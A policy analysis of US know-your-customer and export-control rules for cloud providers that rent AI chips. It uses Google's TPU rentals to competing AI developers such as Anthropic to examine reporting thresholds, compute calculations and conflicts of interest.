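# Cloud know-your-customer rules when the provider competes with its customers: Google's TPUs

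## Customer checks, rented chips and the question of a rival as reporter

Google trains its Gemini AI models on chips it designs itself, and it also rents those chips to companies whose models compete with Gemini. One such company is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025), the part of Google that rents out computing power, announced that Anthropic would greatly expand its use of Google's chips to "train and serve the next generations of Claude models".

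This may matter to more than the two companies and the competition authorities, because governments have begun to look to cloud providers for information about who trains AI models. On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule under which American cloud providers would check the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. The reporting duty would not cover Anthropic's training runs, because Anthropic is an American company, but Google would have to report a developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi that rented the same chips to train a large enough model.

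### Rented computers, TPUs and the size of a training run

The industry calls this kind of rental infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The provider supplies processing power, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them. The definition Commerce proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers free trials, virtual machines that share one physical computer, and whole machines reserved for a single customer. In all of these, the customer controls the operating system and applications while the provider controls the hardware. Using a chatbot is different, because the model is already there and the user installs nothing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud firms as intermediaries in AI regulation, excludes such ready-made services from its definition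 of a compute provider. The distinction matters because an IaaS customer can use the same rented machine to host a shop's website or to train a model, and the provider does not choose which.

Google's chips are called Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers arranged in grids, or matrices, and most of the work of training or running it is multiplying those matrices. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly, because it also has to handle everything else a computer does. A TPU gives up much of that flexibility. Google Cloud tells customers that the chip has fast memory and units built for matrix multiplication, and that it suits models that "train for weeks or months". It also tells them that the chip does not suit programs that branch often or need high-precision arithmetic. Google links up to several thousand TPUs for a single job. The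 best-known alternative is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia and others sell.

Google was using TPUs in its own projects by 2015 and opened them to outside users in 2018, according to TechTarget's glossary entry *tensor processing unit (TPU)*. For years outsiders could use them only through Google's cloud. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, still described the chips that way in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). That description is now out of date, because Google Cloud (2026) announced in April 2026 that Anthropic would get some of its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. When a chip reaches its user through another firm, it is less clear which firm is the provider that should know the customer.

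The 2024 proposal defines a training run as any process by which a model "learns from data through the use of computing power". In practice, the software feeds the model a batch of text or images, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Each round takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications).

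Two abbreviations cause confusion here. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is an amount, and FLOP/s is a speed, much as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early proposal for customer checks of this kind, use the speed to describe hardware and the amount to describe what goes into a model. The conversion between them is short:

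total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually reached

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that delays in moving data hold them to half that speed. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second, so the run reaches 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. By then it has used about 56 million chip-hours. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which is why Egan and Heim think a provider can work out total operations without looking at the customer's data or code.

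The figure of 10^26 operations recurs throughout American policy on large models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used it as a provisional threshold for reporting a model. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. They also expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace the largest runs grow between eightfold and sixty-fourfold in three years, so a fixed threshold that covers a few developers one year soon covers many more. More efficient algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Egan and Heim therefore wanted government to review the threshold regularly with industry.

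### How banks came to know their customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are, keep records of them and sometimes report them. Banking has the most mature version. In the United States, the main source is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act later amended. A bank must verify the identity of new customers, keep the records and report suspicious activity to the government. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Banks examine customers who look riskier more closely, and they continue monitoring after an account opens. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a unit of the Treasury, supervises compliance and investigates. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes standards that its member countries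 write into their own law.

The law makes banks report on their customers because people who launder money need accounts, the state cannot watch every account, and the bank already sees the transactions. But the banks' record shows that a reporting duty achieves little by itself, since a firm may not inform on its paying customers until it is penalized for failing to. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reporting rose sharply.

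Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now itself a crime. Egan and Heim expect similar evasion with computing power, since a developer could break a large training project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, or buy from several providers that do not share information. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that compliance cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, but they think a scheme limited to the very largest users of computing power would cost far less, because it would affect few customers and providers.

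Banking offers less guidance on how to handle reports made by a competitor, because a bank seldom competes with the people it reports. It may be reluctant to lose a depositor's business, but it would not gain if the depositor's next product were delayed.

### Why the cloud

The idea of customer checks for cloud providers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to steal data or spy and then moving to new ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office behind the 2024 proposal, explained that such short-lived accounts are hard to trace, and that attackers could also rent through foreign resellers who might not record their customers' identities. A January 2021 executive order required Commerce to propose identity checks. The October 2023 order extended the scheme to AI training, on the grounds that a large model might help someone carry out or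 automate cyberattacks. In its announcement of the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the bureau pointed out that other industries already had know-your-customer requirements.

The argument for using cloud providers as a source of information about AI rests mostly on what large runs need. Heim and colleagues describe data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, which cost so much upfront that developers often rent them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a project in which the research group Epoch AI estimates who holds the world's AI hardware. In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's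 compute?* estimates that Google owns the most, with around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs make up about three quarters of Google's share.

So a rule that binds a few companies could in principle cover most of the places where a very large training run can happen. But these estimates measure who owns the chips and give little information about how they are used. Epoch AI explains that Google's share includes the chips its own AI laboratory trains on, the chips that run its other services, and the chips it rents to outsiders.

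Remote customers are also hard for a government to see by other means, because export controls were developed around shipments. A company that buys restricted chips has to get them across a border, but it can rent them over the internet without anything being shipped. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that Chinese firms could use controlled American chips through the cloud with no formal oversight, and that American providers had no obligation to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department's remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has changed part of this. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can cut off access to a chip at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled.

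Governments could instead ask AI developers to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report, and a cloud provider's records offer an outside check. They also note that governments have long used private firms in this way. Airlines verify and record passengers, and some countries require telecommunications companies to retain data on their customers' activities. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, has publicly called for KYC-style checks on users of powerful AI infrastructure.

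When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, before AI training was part of the plan, most of those who replied expected a burden on providers. Some warned that foreign customers might leave for foreign clouds if Commerce restricted their access, and some thought the checks would fail because capable attackers know how to get around identity verification. That last objection seems strong for hackers, who may need only a few servers for a week and a plausible email address, but it is weaker for large training runs. Heim and colleagues are concerned with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a customer on that scale will usually have to negotiate a contract. A shell company could still sign one, so it matters who the beneficial owners are.

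### One customer, four relations

All of this assumes that the provider is a fairly disinterested intermediary between the customer and the government, but Google both rents TPUs to Anthropic and competes with it.

Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services. It also invests in Anthropic and can tie part of its funding to the company's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Google sells access to Claude to its own cloud customers, including Shopify and Replit, and competes with Anthropic through Gemini. When the FTC published its staff's study of three such partnerships, it noted that every cloud company involved "also develops AI models and products".

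These interests conflict. As an investor and a reseller, Google gains when Claude does well, and as a supplier it has reason not to irritate a large customer with intrusive questions. As a rival, it would gain from a delay to Claude and from early knowledge of what Anthropic is building. The FTC's staff listed a related concern to watch, which is that the partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers that they may be able to use in their own competing products. The staff pooled what they had learned about the three partnerships and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, so their concern is not evidence that Google has misused such information. Still, a reporting duty would give a provider a legal reason to collect and organize facts a competitor would want about a customer's training, such as who is behind it and how large it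 is.

A rule about customers produces no report on Google's own training runs, because those runs have no customer. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to keep equivalent records of their internal use, and Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal.

This arrangement raises two questions. The first is which customers, chips and runs the rules cover. The 2024 proposal is about foreign customers, the remote access rule concerns data centers serving companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and some TPUs now reach their users through firms other than Google. The second is whether a rival can be trusted to apply the rules. The law would make Google a reporting agent, a private firm that serves as the government's source of information about its customers. A neutral reporting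 agent would have to report fully and accurately, hold itself to the standard it applied to everyone else, and not use what it learned to compete.

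## The 2024 proposed rule: who is identified and what is reported

The 2024 proposed rule would require American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers, but to report only the few that train very large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the regulatory text in an archive of AI laws and policies. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. Whether it would cover a given training run on Google's chips depends on a handful of definitions.

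### The two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. It listed the records a provider should keep, including the customer's name, national identification number, means of payment and the internet addresses the customer connects from. The order, which does not mention AI, also required Commerce to propose a way to restrict foreign customers who use American servers for cyberattacks, and allowed exemptions for providers with good security practices.

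President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, added the training reports (Federal Register, 2023). It gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign person who "transacts with" them to train a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information about its own customers.

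The Commerce Department met the 90-day deadline almost to the day and missed the 180-day deadline by about two and a half years. Both orders base these duties on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. This helps explain why the 2024 proposal covers only foreign customers.

### Identifying a foreign customer

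The proposal defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers IaaS. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. American resellers also count as providers, but they may adopt the identification procedures of the company they buy from. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers after commenters argued in 2021 that the first order did not extend to them. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the higher adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which the bureau did not expect to be affected.

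A foreign customer is one that is not a United States person. Foreigners can own or control an American company, so the provider would also have to identify each beneficial owner, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are United States persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

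If a developer in Paris rents chips through its own Delaware company, the customer is American, but a French founder with a 30 percent stake would still bring the account under the rule. If five founders living in France each hold 20 percent, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to decide whether any of them has "substantial control". The bureau asked the public what that phrase should mean.

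Each provider would write its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the name and address of the customer and its beneficial owners, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
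- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

The bureau dropped the national identification number that the 2021 order had listed, because it thought checking such numbers would be burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would verify the customer's identity through documents, other methods or both, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. In its program, the provider would have to specify when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were pending, and when it would close the account of someone it could not identify. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

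Every year the provider would have to certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also have to describe its tools for detecting a reportable training run, list its foreign resellers, and give details of accounts whose foreign holders it had not verified. Commerce could demand a copy of the program within ten days, assess a provider's compliance whenever it chose, and request an audit. The bureau asked for comments on regular audits but did not propose them.

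Foreign resellers would need their own identification programs, and the American provider would be responsible for them. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

In estimating costs, the bureau assumed that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 accounts subject to the rule each year, and that each takes about 20 minutes to check. That number of accounts seems low for a company like Amazon or Google, and 20 minutes is little time to check a customer that hides behind several layers of ownership.

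The program would have to include methods of keeping the records from outsiders and from employees "without a need-to-know". For a provider that competes with its customers, this is the closest the proposal comes to requiring an information barrier. But it does not define who needs to know, and it does not forbid employees with a proper reason to see the records from using them for other purposes. For example, a Google manager who allocated TPUs among outside customers and the Gemini team could have a legitimate need for information about both.

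### Exemptions and restrictions

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification program if the provider set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Under this security program, the provider would look for warning signs, or "Red Flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by monitoring or closing accounts. The provider's board or senior management would have to approve the program. Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time.

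Commerce would also give credit for helping investigators and for joining a consortium in which providers share data on abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, brought industry participants together to study how such programs and a consortium might work.

An exempt provider would still have to report training runs, but it would no longer need an identification program, and the need-to-know clause is part of the requirements for that program. It would also stop sending Commerce the yearly description of how it detects large training runs. A big provider with a strong security team is the most likely to win an exemption, so the companies with the most training runs to report could face the lightest rules about who inside the company sees the information. This looks like a drafting mistake, which Commerce could correct by moving the clause.

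The Secretary of Commerce could also ban or set conditions on accounts for a specific foreign person or for people in a specific foreign jurisdiction. To do so, the Secretary would have to find a pattern of cyberattacks through American cloud services, or a significant number of people in that jurisdiction who use or offer the services for attacks. Training a large model would not be sufficient grounds. A restriction could last up to a year before the Secretary had to renew it, and providers would have at least 180 days to implement it.

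Providers could refer a customer to the Secretary for such a measure, so Google could start an inquiry into a company that competes with Gemini. Google could not impose the restriction itself. The Secretary would first have to weigh the evidence, consult other departments, and consider both the effect on legitimate business and whether the measure would put American cloud providers at a competitive disadvantage. No provision requires a provider to disclose that it competes with the customer it is referring.

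### What triggers a training report

A provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The proposal describes such a model as one with "potential capabilities" that could aid malicious cyber activity.

The definition starts from a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without people labeling the examples, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and works across many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as designing biological weapons or automatically finding software vulnerabilities, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model with other "technical parameters of concern" could also count. Either kind of model must have capabilities that could help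 with cyberattacks or related activity. These include producing disinformation and tricking people into revealing information.

Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive email, so the list excludes few of them. Whether a model is covered would depend mainly on technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish separately and update as the technology changed. The bureau indicated that these might include the amount of computing used in training, but the proposed text gives no number.

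Until Commerce set its own conditions, the provisional test in Order 14110 applied. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a condition about the cluster, so a model met it only if both of these were true:

- it required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- its developer trained it on a cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

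"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in American export controls. It includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable, and the government may infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores the facts. A provider therefore could not protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask what a customer's 20,000 chips were for. But a customer that rents chips to run a finished model could often use them to train a new one, and the phrase "could result" does not specify how likely that has to be, so the provider would have to decide. The bureau asked for suggestions of warning signs that would create a presumption of training, which would have reduced the provider's discretion.

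In the bureau's simplest example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's computers, and the agreement itself is reportable. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its computing infrastructure. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model, the investor must report the deal. So the drafters had considered a provider that owns part of its customer, but they gave no example of a provider that competes with its customer.

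In a third example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client in a building someone else owns, and the company doing the training must report. A transaction can also become reportable partway through, if changes to a smaller run give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

### A laboratory in Paris rents TPUs

Suppose a laboratory in Paris rents 10,000 of Google's Ironwood chips, the seventh generation of TPU, in one data center. Take the peak speed of each chip as 4.6 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, and assume that the laboratory achieves 40 percent of it:

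10,000 × 4.6 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.84 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.84 × 10^19) = about 5.4 million seconds, or 63 days

A run that starts on 1 April therefore passes 10^26 operations on 3 June. It still does not meet the provisional test in Order 14110, which also requires the cluster to have a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. This cluster's peak is 4.6 × 10^19, less than half of that. The laboratory would need about 21,700 Ironwood chips to reach the required peak. With 22,000 chips, it would meet both parts of the test and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

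The cluster condition leaves a large gap. A developer with 21,000 Ironwoods would stay just under 10^20 operations per second, so it would not meet the test, yet in a year at 40 percent utilization it could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, twelve times the 10^26 threshold. Commerce could have avoided this by setting a condition based only on total operations, which would also require Google to report the 10,000-chip run.

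The deadline is 15 days from the transaction or from the provider's knowledge of it, and the proposal counts an agreement as a transaction. If the laboratory in the 22,000-chip version signs its contract on 1 March and describes the planned run in it, the natural reading is that Google must report by 16 March. That is two weeks before training starts and about six weeks before the run passes 10^26 operations. If the laboratory instead claimed that it was renting the chips to serve an existing model, and Google first had reason to believe otherwise on 20 April, the report would be due on 5 May. If the laboratory rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to report to Google, and Google would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

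The report identifies the laboratory and its ultimate beneficial owner, and includes the addresses, payment details and access records that Google collects for an identification program. On the training run itself, Google must give:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- "information on training practices", including what appears, from a garbled phrase, to be the model of chip;
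- the policies for storing the trained model's weights (its parameters) and controlling access to them;
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

Google would certify that its report was true, correct and complete. Commerce could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and Google would have 15 days to answer. Google would also have 15 days to correct an error after learning of it. The reporting provisions would give the laboratory no right to see or dispute what Google had filed.

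Failing to file a report and filing a false or misleading one are both violations. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the laboratory's first 10^26 operations would cost about $30 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $60 million. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties give a provider a strong reason to report when in doubt. They do much less to discourage it from reporting a rival too readily, because an unnecessary report would not be a violation if it was accurate.

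### American customers and Google's own models

If Anthropic rented the same 22,000 chips for the same run, Google would not have to report it, because the duty covers only transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, and Anthropic is an American company that would be training the model for itself. The words "on behalf of" should stop a foreign developer from avoiding the report by renting through an American intermediary.

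Google's own training also falls outside the proposed rule because it involves no customer or transaction. The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, and a transaction as a transfer of value. When Google assigns TPUs to a Gemini run, there is no outside party, contract or payment, so there would be nothing to report even if Google were a foreign company. Order 14110 separately required Google and other developers in America to report on themselves.

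The proposal is harder to apply to Google's foreign subsidiaries. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, is based in London, and a British subsidiary is a foreign person under the proposal's definitions. If such a subsidiary paid its American parent for TPUs to train a large model, the payment would look like a reportable transaction. The text does not mention affiliated companies, and a provider would have good reason to read that omission as an exemption.

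So if a Paris developer, Anthropic and Google each did an identical run on identical chips, Google would report only the Paris developer's. The difference comes from the law and isn't evidence of bias by Google. But it means Google could report on foreign competitors of Gemini and would never report on Gemini itself.

### What the comments objected to

Commerce received nearly 500 comments, according to BSA, a software trade association that filed one of them. BSA wanted a narrower rule that focused on foreign ownership and cost providers less. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, raised security concerns about the requirements.

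Microsoft publicly supported customer checks, but it asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposed rule, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

In 2021, at the first stage, Google Cloud and Microsoft asked Commerce to pull back, arguing that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*. In 2024 NetChoice, a trade association that represents Google and Amazon, called the identity checks "overly burdensome" and warned that they could help foreign competitors.

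NetChoice also used its comment to attack Microsoft, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. The group argued that the rule would make the government even more dependent on Microsoft, and cited the company's recent security breaches. This is ordinary lobbying, but it shows a group that represents cloud providers using a security proceeding against a rival.

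The i2Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and other internet infrastructure firms, argued that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. This worry had some basis, because the bureau had explained that the definition included content delivery networks and proxy services. SIIA, another software association, was concerned about the cost to small and medium-sized businesses. A rule limited to very large training runs would spare most of these smaller companies, because few of them could host one.

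Many industry commenters preferred abuse-deterrence programs to identity checks. In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other trade groups argued that attackers would give false identities and that foreign customers would lose trust in American clouds. They asked Commerce to cover the AI reports in a separate rule and to limit them to countries of concern. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also recommended finishing the identification rules first. It pointed out that Commerce still had to work out how to tell whether a model had the relevant capabilities.

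The most serious legal objection came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties organization. The Stored Communications Act protects the customer records of companies that provide computer storage or processing to the public. The government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a customer's name, address or payment details from such a company. The training reports would give it the same information automatically. The center argued that general emergency powers could not override a specific statute, and that Commerce should drop the reports or limit them to providers outside the act. Cloud industry trade associations asked Commerce to clarify the same point. If the center is right, the training report as drafted would be unlawful for most large cloud providers.

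The center accepted that the identification program was lawful but thought it collected too much. It argued that two years of records on every foreign customer would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. It also worried that Americans would have to upload passports to prove their status, and that providers would keep the copies. The passport concern may be somewhat overstated, because the proposal also counts anyone located in the United States as a United States person.

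Neither the Center for Democracy & Technology nor the eleven trade associations raised the possibility that a provider might compete with the customers it reports, though others among the nearly 500 comments may have. The associations did object that providers do not readily have access to their customers' training or cybersecurity practices. To complete its report on the laboratory in Paris, Google would therefore have to ask how the laboratory protects its model weights and whether anyone has stolen them. The associations presented this as a practical difficulty for the provider, but the laboratory would also be giving a competitor information the competitor would not otherwise have.

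The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* objected that the proposal had very few provisions for checking whether providers followed their own procedures, and suggested that each provider submit a small random sample of cases every year. If someone other than Google drew the sample, it could show whether Google had questioned a rival more closely than an ordinary customer. But the suggested sample would cover the identification and abuse-deterrence programs, not the training reports.

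## The duties that bind cloud providers now

Commerce never finalized the 2024 proposal. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires Google to verify the identity of all its foreign customers, or to tell the government when one of them trains a very large model. Google's current duties come mainly from export controls. Since 19 November 2026, these have included the remote access rule, which may require a provider to get a license before supplying large amounts of computing power to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

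### What happened to the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

Commerce could finish the half of the proposal that covers identity checks, because it rests on Order 13984, which still stands. The training reports depended on Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The president holds the emergency powers behind both orders and has to delegate them, so Commerce would probably need a new order before it could require the reports.

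The revocation also ended the provisional 10^26 threshold and the federal requirement that developers report on their own largest models. This freed Google from having to report on Gemini and from a possible duty to report on a laboratory in Paris.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another Biden-era rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some closed models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In between, companies were unsure which parts were still valid, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

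### Red flags and license conditions

When the bureau dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it published guidance for companies that sell or rent out advanced chips. The bureau warned that exporters might need a license to ship chips to a foreign IaaS provider if they knew the provider would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The warning applied if the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also covered Americans who supported such training in other ways.

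The bureau also listed red flags, such as a buyer whose data center lacks the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. Guidance like this creates no new offense, but "knowledge" is defined to include deliberate ignorance, so a company that saw a published red flag and shipped anyway will struggle to claim that it didn't know.

The guidance did not cover most commercial rental. For example, it did not apply to a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot on American chips in Malaysia unless someone had reason to connect the model with weapons or military intelligence.

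In January 2026 the bureau made customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The American seller needs evidence of those checks to get its license.

### How the remote access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends this approach to data centers elsewhere. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 lists the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including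 China, Iran and North Korea.

A company already needed a license to send advanced chips to embargoed countries, or to any company with its headquarters there. Whether it needs one now also depends on who uses the data center over the internet. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centers in embargoed countries.

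Suppose Google wants to ship Ironwood chips to a data center in Finland and rent them to an AI company in Hangzhou. Google would keep the chips, and no hardware would go to China. Before November, Google generally would not have needed a license unless it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Now it needs one before shipping the chips if the rental is large enough. This would still apply if Google shipped the chips directly from a factory in Taiwan, because American export controls also cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

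If the chips are already in Finland when the Hangzhou company first asks to rent them, the change of use can itself require a license. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then apply for it. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

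"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposal. For a new shipment, the relevant knowledge is the exporter's at the time of the transaction. The bureau reviews license applications case by case, so a license requirement is not formally a ban.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble obtaining more American chips. That threat is serious for an operator that buys new hardware every year but weak for one that has all the chips it needs.

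The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent far more computing power than the threshold to rank its products. But chips that train a recommender can generally train a language model too, so a provider relying on this exception has to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is.

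### The five countries and the monthly reports

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Commerce considers more likely than most to let chips leak to other countries. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

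Google can use this exemption to send TPUs to its own data center in Singapore. It would have to report the shipment even if it planned to use every chip for Gemini, whereas the 2024 proposal would not have required it to report its own use. The exemption covers only the license for the destination, so if Google rents enough of those chips to the company in Hangzhou, it still needs a license for that use.

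The rule is "interim final", which means that its duties already bind companies but its text may change. It took effect on publication. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual comment period before publication, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first such case they had seen. This may matter to companies that need an ambiguity cleared up, because the office that answers questions about the rule did not write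 it.

### Chips on American soil

It is not obvious whether the rule covers data centers in the United States. The bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers" and its press release to data centers "in third countries", but the background section describes a control on data centers "wherever located".

Three acts need a license: export, reexport and in-country transfer. Under the export regulations, an export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its use or user within a single foreign country. Renting out a chip that stays in Iowa is none of these, so the better reading is that the rule does not cover chips in American data centers, even if the customer is in Beijing.

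Another law firm's analysis, Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), supports this reading. It explains that the bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. In the firm's view, the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not abandon it.

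So the Hangzhou company could rent 5,000 TPUs in Iowa without a license under this rule or a report to Commerce, while the same rental in Finland would need a license. The 2024 proposal would have treated the two rentals alike, because it covered American providers and their foreign customers wherever the machines were. The government can watch chips only if someone tells it who the customer is, and no rule now requires that for most foreign customers renting in Iowa. This weakens the argument that chips at home are easier to watch, though they may still be easier for a provider to switch off. Sanctions law still forbids serving listed people and companies, and the military-use warnings from May 2025 still apply to American providers.

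### How much computing power needs a license

The rule applies when a data center provides the covered customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this measure to its chip controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on eight-bit numbers as on sixteen-bit numbers gets the same score either way, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

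Ironwood performs about 4,614 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

4,614 × 8 = about 36,900 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 36,900 = about 325 chips

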